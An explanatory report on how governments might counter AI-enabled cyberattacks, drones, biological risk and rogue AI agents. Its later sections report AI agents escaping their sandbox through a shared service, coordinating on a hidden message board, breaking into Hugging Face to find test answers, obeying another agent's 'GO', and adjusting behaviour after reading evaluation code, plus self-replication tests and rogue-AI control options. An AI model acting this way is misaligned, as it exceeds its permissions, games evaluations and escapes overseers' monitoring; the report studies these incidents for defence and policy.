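Britain is planning a much larger project. On 27 May 2026 Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, announced a blueprint for building AI agents into "machine speed cyber defense", SecurityWeek reports. On 7 July the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, set out the plan under the name Cyber Shield. Some AI agents would probe systems for weaknesses while others defended them in real time. The NCSC says the plan is needed because attackers can now do in minutes some work that once took weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears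 Escalate* reports that the NCSC had not yet detected an attack by fully autonomous AI, so the plan is partly a preparation for such attacks.

A critic quoted by SecurityBrief UK objects that Cyber Shield has no timeline or budget and that parts of it depend on research that nobody has done yet. Nearly a third of the government's computer systems are outdated, according to the National Audit Office, and half of the vulnerable ones have no fully funded repair plan. The critic adds that an AI agent can't repair a system that nobody knows exists. This objection applies more to the order of the work than to the shield itself. An agent could help draw up the missing inventory, but it can't patch a system whose supplier no longer issues patches, and replacing such systems takes money.

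### American programmes and Senator Warner's claim

The United States began earlier. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, in which AI systems found, exploited and repaired flaws in real open-source programs without human help. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, if the developer agrees. American agencies also tested Mythos on their own networks.

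At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. On 23 June a US official confirmed a much weaker claim to the Associated Press, that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in some classified systems (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

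The break-in was a test by the government's own side, though posts on social media called it a breach of the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who had repeated Warner's words in The Economist, later wrote that taking them literally would be a mistake, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out the caveats. Warner was also arguing for compulsory testing of new models, so he had a reason to choose a striking example.

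More than 100 security experts told the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The experts wanted the government to lift the June ban on foreign access, so they had a reason to play down the danger. Classified networks are also usually cut off from the public internet, and testers working for the government may have started with access that no criminal would have.

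The confirmed part of the story still supports early government access to frontier models, because the testers found flaws in secret systems before an enemy used them. However, even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that same month, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

### Organisations that install repairs slowly

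Large technology companies can use a better model to improve their security within weeks, but most organisations can't. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install security updates late. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

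Murphy and Stone think this neglect used to be almost rational. Skilled attackers were scarce, so most badly defended companies escaped their attention. Suppose an attack on a small firm has a one in ten chance of earning £5,000, for an expected return of £500. If the attempt takes a week of skilled work worth £2,000, the firm isn't worth attacking. In March 2026 the NCSC put the cost of one AI attempt on a simulated company network at about £65. At that price the firm becomes a target, even if AI is no better at breaking in than the human was.

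In March, no public model could finish that simulated attack. Another simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. By July, the strongest closed models were completing it in six or seven out of ten attempts, and the open-weight Kimi K3 in one out of ten. The simulated networks were weakly defended, as are the networks of many small firms.

A better model would have done little to help some victims of two older attacks. In 2017 the WannaCry attack locked hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. It used a flaw that the NSA had known about for years, but Microsoft had published a repair two months before the attack. The same year, Equifax, an American credit agency, learned of a serious flaw in March and repaired most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May,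 went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole records on about 148 million Americans.

Murphy and Stone attribute WannaCry to North Korea and the Equifax theft to China, so neither attack shows what non-state actors can do alone. But the victims' mistakes would have helped any attacker. In both cases, victims had not installed an available patch. Finding the flaw and writing the patch, the steps where AI helps most, were already done. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to automate patching and make a complete list of its systems.

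AI makes such delays more dangerous because a model can turn a published repair into a working attack, as in Epoch's Firefox test. Murphy and Stone expect that slow organisations will have to install repairs faster than today's best defenders do just to stay as safe as they are now. Some can hand the job to a provider. A company that rents its servers from Google, for example, gets part of Google's security but still has to maintain any software it wrote itself.

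### Do defenders gain in the long run?

Garfinkel and Dafoe offer a more hopeful theory, which Murphy and Stone summarise. A program has a limited number of flaws. When neither side searches much, an attacker who finds a flaw has probably found one the defender missed. But the defender finds nearly all the flaws when both sides search thoroughly, which leaves the attacker few to exploit.

In a simple version, a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share f of them. If an organisation has installed a share r of the defender's repairs, the number of flaws an attacker can use against it is

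100 × f × (1 − r × f)

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the organisation installs every repair | Usable flaws if it installs half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

As attackers' and defenders' AI improves, an organisation that installs every software fix goes through a dangerous period and then recovers, while one that installs only half of them keeps getting less secure. The optimists can therefore be right about the first kind of organisation, and Murphy and Stone about the second.

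By the same formula, matching the attackers' AI helps organisations most when they already install repairs on time. If attackers find 90% of the flaws and defenders only 50%, the prompt organisation faces 45 usable flaws and the slow one 67.5. If the defenders also reach 90%, the prompt organisation's number falls by four-fifths, to 9, but the slow one's falls by only about a quarter, to 49.5.

In real programs, two sides with similar models would tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But new features bring new flaws, so the supply never quite runs out, and AI lets people without programming experience add software that nobody has checked. Defenders do have an advantage, because they can search new code before they release it. Google's AI found a flaw this way in SQLite, a widely used database program, after human reviewers had missed it. In July 2025 Google's agent found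 another SQLite flaw, known only to attackers, in time for it to be fixed before they could use it.

Companies that make heavy use of AI in security save more than $2 million per data breach on average, according to IBM figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Some of that saving probably comes from these companies already being rich and well organised.

At least one defender needs models about as good as the attackers' to search widely shared software for flaws. Companies can do this instead of governments, as OpenAI's programme and a private firm did for PHP. Hospitals and town councils don't each need such models, and most would gain more from automatic updates, a list of their own computers and the money to replace the oldest ones.

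## Do drones and biological weapons have to be countered with AI?

The case for governments using AI to counter attackers' AI is weaker for drones and biological weapons than for computer networks, because nets can stop drones and masks can keep out viruses. But attackers' use of AI makes some existing defences less reliable.

### Drone attacks since Mosul

During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters dropped grenades and small bombs on Iraqi troops from drones that anyone could buy in a shop. According to Brookings' *Cascading chaos*, American special forces noted that such drones damaged morale because of the uncertainty they created.

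Drone attacks by non-state armed groups have since spread widely. ACLED, which records political violence around the world, counts 469 such groups that used drones in attacks at least once in the five years to 2025, 58 of them for the first time in 2025 (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). More than 90% of attacks by such groups happen in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025).

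Mexico's defence ministry counted five drone attacks by cartels in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to CSIS's *Illicit Innovation*. ABC News' *Mexican army acknowledges some of its soldiers have been killed* gives "at least 260" for the whole of 2023. If the 260 attacks were spread over the whole year, growth had already slowed a great deal.

Later figures conflict. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) summarises a count of 221 attacks from 2021 to 2025 by NCITE, an American research centre on terrorism. The ministry's figures add up to 600 for the first half of that period. NCITE probably missed many attacks in remote villages because they never reached the news. Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026) combines official and independent records and puts the total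 since 2020 above 1,000.

It is also unclear whether attacks in Mexico are still increasing. In September 2026, Fortune's *Mexican drug cartels are increasingly using bomb-laden drones and improvised explosive devices* described a growing problem. In October, the defence secretary said that drone attacks had fallen a lot, but Aristegui Noticias' *Defensa reconoce amenaza nacional por ataques con drones* pointed out that the statement gave no figures or period. Colombia's trend is clearer. Its defence ministry recorded no attacks in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025. ACLED counted fewer attacks but also recorded a steep rise, from 38 in 2024 to 149 in 2025.

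About one in eight of the attacks in NCITE's count were fatal, and they killed 77 people in total. Guns still kill far more people in both countries. But the number of deaths understates the effect. The Jalisco cartel bombed rural parts of Michoacán from the air and drove out tens of thousands of people, according to Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future*.

### How many of these drones use AI?

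As far as the public record shows, people piloted nearly all of these drones. AI could navigate in the pilot's place, keeping the drone on course without instructions, or it could select the target. An ordinary commercial drone can hover steadily and fly home by itself, but it doesn't navigate or select targets in the sense that worries governments.

Claims about AI in this field are often about other technology. Tran, in *Leveling the Battlefield*, writes that drug cartels have adopted "AI-enabled drones", but gives the example of a $5,000 cargo drone, which does not need AI. News reports also described a March 2026 attack on a camp at Gao, in Mali, as a drone swarm, but the rebels used 18 pilots to fly about 25 drones.

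*AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) covers 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in and around the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, between September 2023 and July 2026. Pilots became much better over this period. Among attacks whose pilot the researchers could assess, the share showing only basic skill fell from about 71% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. The improvement came from people learning, helped by practice and by watching the war in Ukraine.

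There is one hint that the drones themselves use AI. According to a copy of the article in Dutch Caribbean News, *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, Lyammouri told Al Jazeera in February 2026 that offline AI tools can help drones avoid detection and jamming. But the only tool the article names is a language model, which groups use to produce training material and press releases. The former Boko Haram members who said AI had helped them improve their drones were also describing advice from a chatbot. The growth in drone attacks is therefore poor evidence that AI has made these groups more capable.

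### Why autonomy weakens jamming

A jammer drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Without instructions, most commercial drones land, hover or drift away. Jamming is the cheapest way to respond to a drone, but it doesn't work on one that steers itself by camera, because that drone has no such link. Many detectors work by picking up the pilot's signal, so they give no early warning of a self-steering drone.

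Drones that a pilot controls through a thin cable give off no radio signal, like self-steering drones, so they show roughly how much the missing signal matters. Lyammouri and Milnes simulated attacks on a military base defended with radar, jamming and interceptors. The base stopped 51% of cable-guided drones and 81% to 95% of attacks that used other tactics. If self-steering drones are similar, the lack of a radio link would hurt defenders badly, but they could still stop about half the drones by other means.

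Those other means depend on detecting the drone. Radar, cameras and microphones can pick it up, but a person or a program has to tell it from a bird at any hour of the day. Most drones in the Sahel data reached their targets two to seven minutes after launch, and detection took up part of that time. Defenders have a good reason to use AI, because software can watch every camera continuously, while people get tired and look away.

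Drone defences need AI that recognises shapes and sounds. This is far simpler than a frontier model, and having the world's best language model would not guarantee that a government could detect a drone. Recognition software is just as useful against a cable-guided drone with a human pilot as against one guided by AI, so defenders need it whether or not the attacker uses AI.

### What it costs to stop a drone

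The price of a single shot is misleading, because some shots miss. If a defender keeps trying until the drone is down,

cost per drone stopped = cost per attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

Unmanned Aerial's *The Economics of Shooting Down a Drone With Another Drone* criticizes published prices for usually leaving out the hit rate. The table uses an assumed hit rate of 50% for every option, only to make them comparable. Real rates vary with the weapon, the drone and the weather.

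| Means | Cost per attempt | Cost per drone stopped | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jamming | Close to zero | Close to zero | Fails without a radio link; can disrupt phones and aircraft |
| Lasers and microwaves | Under $500 | Under $1,000 | The equipment is expensive |
| Guns | Under $2,000 | Under $4,000 | Short range; stray rounds can hit people |
| Interceptor drones | About $3,000 | About $6,000 | Supplies can run out |
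| Missiles | Over $600,000 | Over $1.2 million | Price |
| Nets, walls and shelters | None after construction | None after construction | They protect only what they cover |

The figures for guns and for lasers and microwaves come from *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems Technologies* (2026), which also found that several layers of defence work better than any single one. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* puts Ukraine's interceptor drones in the "low thousands" of dollars, and the $3,000 figure is a guess within that range. The missile price is Unmanned Aerial's figure for shooting down a Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone much larger than the drones the cartels usually fly.

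These prices exclude the equipment. CSIS puts the cost of a portable jammer at about $100,000 and mentions a photograph of a Sinaloa cartel member carrying one. Lyammouri and Milnes put an integrated system for one site at $2 million plus $400,000 a year, or about $4 million over five years. That is $200,000 per drone if the system stops 20 drones in that time, or $20,000 if it stops 200. At a site that is rarely attacked, whether each shot costs $500 or $5,000 therefore makes little difference to the total cost.

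Small Wars Journal's *CBO* (2026) reports a US Congressional Budget Office estimate that protecting 100 American bases with layered defences would cost up to $7.4 billion, or $74 million a base, plus $500 million a year in running costs. No government could afford to protect every school and power station this way.

It is harder to say whether such systems work, because most bases in the Sahel had none. Defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 incidents. Lyammouri and Milnes therefore replayed the documented attacks thousands of times in a simulation. An undefended simulated base lost an average of 21 lives a year, and one with an integrated system lost about three. These results depend on assumptions, including hit rates from Ukraine, and on how often attackers strike, which few sites seem to estimate well. The simulation also shows large savings for gold mines, although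 nobody has yet documented a direct drone strike on a mine in the region.

Much of the remaining danger comes from people on the ground. Attacks that combined drones with fighters made up 16% of the simulated attacks on military bases but caused 65% of the casualties, since counter-drone equipment doesn't stop the fighters. Smoke grenades, which hide soldiers from a drone's camera and cost as little as $25 each, cut casualties by 17 to 25% at every level of equipment. If they reduced deaths by the same share, they would save about four or five lives a year at an undefended base. Lyammouri and Milnes found no case of anyone in the region using smoke against a drone.

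Owning a better version of the attacker's weapon did not protect drone bases in the Sahel. Mali and Niger both have the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish military drone far more capable than the rebels' own. Rebels struck buildings that controlled Mali's TB2s in 2025 and captured an intact control station in April 2026. In January 2026, Islamic State fighters reached the airfield outside Niger's capital where the country keeps its TB2s and damaged at least three hangars. There is no record of any counter-drone system firing during that attack. The TB2s may still have helped both governments find and kill rebels elsewhere.

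### Would a ban on autonomous weapons favour armed groups?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. *Cascading chaos*, published by Brookings, reports that 28 countries had called for a ban by 2022, but argues that a ban would apply only to states and would increase the advantage of armed groups, which would keep using these weapons. Tran also stresses that non-state actors don't follow international rules on using such technology.

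Terrorist groups won't obey a treaty, but a treaty can still affect them indirectly. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, obliges its members to make chemical weapons a crime at home, which gives the police a reason to act before an attack. The objection that a ban on autonomous weapons would leave states exposed to these groups also assumes that states need autonomous weapons to defend themselves against autonomous weapons, and that groups would get them just as easily if states stopped making them.

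Supporters of a ban can answer the first assumption by pointing out that nets, guns, smoke and radar would all remain legal. This reply is convincing in most cases. A crew needs 30 to 60 seconds to engage a drone, according to Lyammouri and Milnes, and usually has a few minutes, so there is time for a person to approve each shot.

When many drones arrive together, a crew that deals with them one at a time may not have time to stop them all. A system that fires automatically would then save lives. Warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles since around 1980. A ban on every weapon that chooses its own target would forbid such systems, but a ban could be narrower. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and only restricting the rest. Under those rules, a state could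 still use automatic weapons against drones.

A narrow ban would weaken states somewhat on the attack. An army could not send a self-steering drone to hunt fighters where jamming blocks the drone's radio, while the fighters might still use such drones against the army. This is a real disadvantage in a war against insurgents, but much less of one for a government protecting an airport, because hunting the attackers then mostly means finding out who and where they are. Brookings objects to a ban, but it also wants democratic states to keep humans in charge of decisions to kill.

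The reply to the second assumption is that armed groups rarely build weapons from nothing. If states stopped producing autonomous weapons, groups could not capture them, buy them from corrupt officers or receive them from a sponsor. The captured TB2 station shows that groups do capture military equipment. Lyammouri and Milnes also think that a shortage of drones limits the Sahel's armed groups more than a lack of skill does, and that only a state sponsor or an industry of their own could end the shortage.

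A weapons ban would make the most sophisticated weapons scarcer but have little effect on improvised ones, such as cheap drones. Cartels and rebels modify commercial drones, and one Chinese company, DJI, has about 70% of the world market. The ban would not cover a camera drone that can follow a cyclist, even though similar software might follow a soldier. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026) attributes the rapid spread of drones among Myanmar's armed groups partly to commercial parts and freely available knowledge.

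Governments can also reduce the supply of improvised drones. Cartels buy their drones because they have no factories, so CSIS recommends tracing the purchases and secretly putting trackers in some of the shipments. This could also help people in rural Mexico, where covering the countryside with jammers would be unaffordable and would cut off villagers' phones.

### What AI did for novices in a laboratory

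The ban on biological weapons shows that a state can give up a weapon without giving up its defences against it. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and it did not stop Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, from trying to make such weapons in the 1990s. Yet hardly anyone argues that the convention left its members exposed, because having anthrax does not help a state protect people from an anthrax attack. The comparison with drones is imperfect, since one drone can ram another.

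The worry is that AI will help more people succeed where Aum failed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block help with dangerous biology. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus, using a harmless virus.

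Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Specialists and expert forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without, overestimating how much AI would help and underestimating how hard the work was. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to copy from a video than from a description.

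The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have detected it only about a third of the time. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and tended to get further before failing. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no benefit.

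The participants had it easier than an attacker would in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials secretly and had nothing to fear from the police. But the trial also understates the danger, because it tested only novices and used models that are now more than a year old. Someone with training might recognise a model's mistakes and gain more from its good advice.

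Safety reports on newer models give more cause for concern. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for biological risk, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. In November the company judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability. A company's decision to treat a model as dangerous is not a measurement of its effect on people in a laboratory. It does not prove that novices can now succeed, but it would be unsafe to assume that the 2025 result still holds.

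### Defences against disease

None of the main defences against a biological attack works by copying the weapon. The earliest is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order compare each request with lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. A refusal stops an attacker with excellent advice from an AI model just as well as one with none. Screening works only if suppliers take part, because a customer refused by one company can try another.

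AI creates one problem for screening that may need AI to solve. Software that looks for known sequences can miss a new one that does the same harm. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins had got past some screening programs. They worked with the programs' makers on an update that caught most of the variants. For this problem, defenders have to understand what the newest design tools can produce. Only a few specialised companies and laboratories need this knowledge, and it doesn't have to come from a general-purpose frontier model.

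If screening fails, early detection limits the damage. Doctors report unusual illnesses, and laboratories test patients and sewage for signs of a new disease. If cases double every four days, a health service that notices the outbreak 12 days sooner can act when it is an eighth of the size. AI may help to find unusual patterns in this data, but only if people have reported the illnesses and collected the samples.

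Masks, protective clothing and clean indoor air work even before anyone has identified the germ. If each infected person would normally infect three others, and these measures prevent 70% of infections, each infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak shrinks. The measures work better against some diseases than others, and a government has to have stockpiled the masks before the outbreak begins.

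Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the first fully tested vaccines didn't reach the public until December. AI that produced a perfect design instantly would have saved only a few days of those eleven months, because trials and manufacturing took up nearly all the rest. AI might also help to shorten trials or run factories better, but for the next outbreak a government would probably gain more from spare factories and trials planned in advance than from a better AI model.

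## What could governments do about an AI agent that no one controls?

A rogue AI agent, which no one can reliably stop, would leave the police with nobody to arrest. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that such an agent exists. But in July 2026 AI agents broke into a company that no person had told them to attack, so governments have some reason to plan for agents that are harder to switch off.

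### What an agent would need to survive

An agent has to run on somebody's computers. To keep running without an operator, it would need access to enough of them, money or stolen resources to maintain that access, and some way to avoid removal.

A model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro might run undetected in a data centre, but it is too large to run on a stolen laptop. An agent that used a closed model would also have to copy the weights from the company that made the model, because the company could otherwise cut off the agent's access. An agent that used an open-weight model could download the weights from a public website.

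If a suitable machine rents for $50 an hour, one copy of the agent would have to earn or steal $36,000 every 30 days to pay for it, or run on machines whose owners hadn't noticed it. Human fraudsters sometimes make that much, but each theft gives investigators something to trace.

Whether defenders could get rid of the agent depends on how fast it spreads. If each copy sets up g new copies a day on average, and defenders then remove a share d of all copies, the number grows only if

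(1 + g) × (1 − d) > 1

If ten copies set up five new ones a day, g is 0.5, and defenders have to remove more than a third of all copies each day for the number to fall. If they remove half, 1,000 copies shrink to about one in 24 days. They also have to find that last copy, because it can restart the growth.

According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), an advanced AI system would need data centres, networks, power, factories and robots to operate worldwide. It would need the factories and robots to replace computers as they wear out. An agent might last for months on stolen computing time, but surviving for decades against human opposition would be far harder because people still run the power stations and chip factories.

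In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which tests the separate steps an agent would take to copy itself. Generous and colleagues cite it as a sign that models could one day copy themselves. The best models of the time could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Those models are long out of date. In July, OpenAI (2026) pointed to newer AISI results showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are getting better at long hacking operations, a skill that would help an agent take over computers. As far as is publicly known, models have copied weights and rented machines for themselves only in tests.

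### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in that an AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The system accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers to the public and did not know which AI was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the break-in during an internal test of their hacking ability.

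OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. On 12 May, during training, one of them left a note for others on a shared internal service. Agents then used the service as a message board and found a way through it to the internet. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were online again. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to their test.

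OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the break-in came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the test to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Some agents read the message board and refused to join in. Another noted in its reasoning that nobody had asked it to attack Hugging Face, and paused, but it carried on once a different agent posted "GO". Agents that take orders from one another are harder to control, because one bad instruction can spread to many of them.

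The German broadcaster DW ran Fatimah's (2026) report under the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* objects that 17,600 recorded actions do not make a rogue AI. The agents acted against OpenAI's wishes, but the models ran on the company's own computers, and once it noticed, it stopped the test runs and deactivated the main model. The agents also used stolen resources, including one outside account as a relay and another to store data, but OpenAI does not mention any agent earning money or copying its own weights.

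But OpenAI took a long time to notice. An internal team saw some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't grasp its significance. The alert that led OpenAI to the cause came on 19 July, 68 days after the first note.

OpenAI had also run the test without many of the safeguards that its customers' models have. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring software would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. A company can fix such gaps in its own laboratory, but OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach similar ability soon, and anyone can run those without monitoring.

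### Attempts on government websites

AI agents also tried to hack two government websites in May and June 2026. Cable, Chiu and colleagues found traces of the attempts in public web archives and scanning records (*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026). The agents were looking for data that was already public. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), the targets were school statistics from the US Department of Education and divorce statistics from Library and Archives Canada. On 17 June the agents sent the department more than 200,000 requests, including a crude attempt to get round the site's filters.

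Both attempts failed. Canada said there was no indication that anyone had compromised its systems, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026). The school data matched a question in a public test of AI research skills, so the agents may have been doing a practice task. Cable and colleagues also found agents using aggressive tactics short of hacking on other sites, including those of the White House and several US states. They found no case of agents obtaining anything secret.

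Ordinary security stopped these attempts, so they are weak evidence that agents are dangerous, but better evidence of how hard it is to find out who is responsible. Transluce, the research laboratory that published the findings, told the Education Department on 25 September, 100 days after the attempt. It said the tactics resembled earlier activity it had attributed to OpenAI, but it did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company.

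### Why threats might not work

Threats deter people who can understand them, weigh the consequences and change their plans. Generous and colleagues think a powerful rogue AI is unlikely to share human incentives or make decisions as humans do. Sanctions, lawsuits and even bombs might lose their effect once the AI could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. To deter it, a government would also have to know what, if anything, it stood to lose.

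Gruetzemacher is somewhat more hopeful, arguing that strong infrastructure and credible shutdown plans would make a takeover look riskier to an AI system considering one. This deterrence works by making success unlikely, so the AI would need to plan ahead, even if it didn't fear punishment. But the AI's plan could rest on a mistake, as it did for the agents that kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answers they needed.

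Generous and colleagues propose three preparations. The first is for governments to do their own monitoring alongside the AI companies, including by studying rogue AI in realistic conditions on a machine with no connection to other networks. The July break-in supports the idea but also shows that a government would have to build such a machine carefully. OpenAI's agents were also supposed to have no internet access, but they got out through a service they used to install software.

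Generous and colleagues also want more secrecy about defences. Developers train models on public text, which includes research on catching AI that misbehaves, and they compare this to giving an adversary one's war plans. Once online, some of OpenAI's agents read the published paper and code for their test and changed their behaviour as a result. But what they read misled them, because OpenAI's internal version was different. Keeping a few details private may therefore provide much of the benefit of complete secrecy, which would also stop other companies from learning from break-ins like this one.

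Their third proposal is to prepare response teams and resources before a malicious AI escapes human control. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A government team would need a similar rule and the legal power to make a company obey it. Generous and colleagues say all three proposals will need legislation.

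### Three drastic options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the US government. Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". The paper examines three of them and leaves out smaller steps, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

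#### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces a pulse that causes sudden high voltages in wires on the ground. At the standard peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre wire picks up

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

which can destroy small components. But a windowless metal building weakens the pulse tenfold, to 50 volts in the same wire, and large data centres may have similar protection. Nobody could know how many computers would survive without trying it.

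A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them. The explosions would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. The pulse would also damage the power grids and telephone networks that people need to live and to fight the AI. The AI might recover from backups before people did. Vermeer doubts this option is viable and thinks other measures would be better if the government could identify specific targets.

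#### An internet shutdown

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies. One way would be for the largest network companies to stop directing traffic to one another. The US government would need control of nearly all of them at once, but most are probably based abroad. Automatic systems would also try to undo the change.

Another way would be to switch off the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine in the United States and the rest in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired. But people need names much more than software does, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly.

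Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private networks would still carry some traffic.

Any of these methods could cripple banking, public safety and the control systems of power and water companies. The methods would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and delete its copies, and organise that work without the internet.

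#### AI sent against the rogue AI

Vermeer considers two kinds of specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines the rogue AI was using and take up the computing power it needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Both would have to be good at breaking into computers, and both could damage uninvolved people's machines.

A hunter AI under tight human control might lose to a rogue AI with no such limits, but one with enough freedom to win might go rogue itself. A built-in off switch would help, though the rogue AI might find and use it. The defenders' main advantage would be computing power, since they could use whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it could. Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or a shutdown, though the idea remains highly speculative.

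This is also the only one of the three options that requires a government to have abilities similar to the opponent's, though more computing power could make up for a weaker model. An internet shutdown mostly requires the cooperation of companies and other countries.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

All three options assume that the government knows it is fighting a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at RAND in which the players had to act before they knew this. It ran four times, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. The participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

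At the start of the story, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

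The best response depended on the attacker. If China was responsible, the players thought the attack would be an act of war, and the United States might have to mobilise forces near Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so acting on a wrong guess about the attacker could prevent the response that was needed.

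The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a way to talk to China set up before the crisis. In every run, some players argued that defending against such attacks in future would probably require AI.

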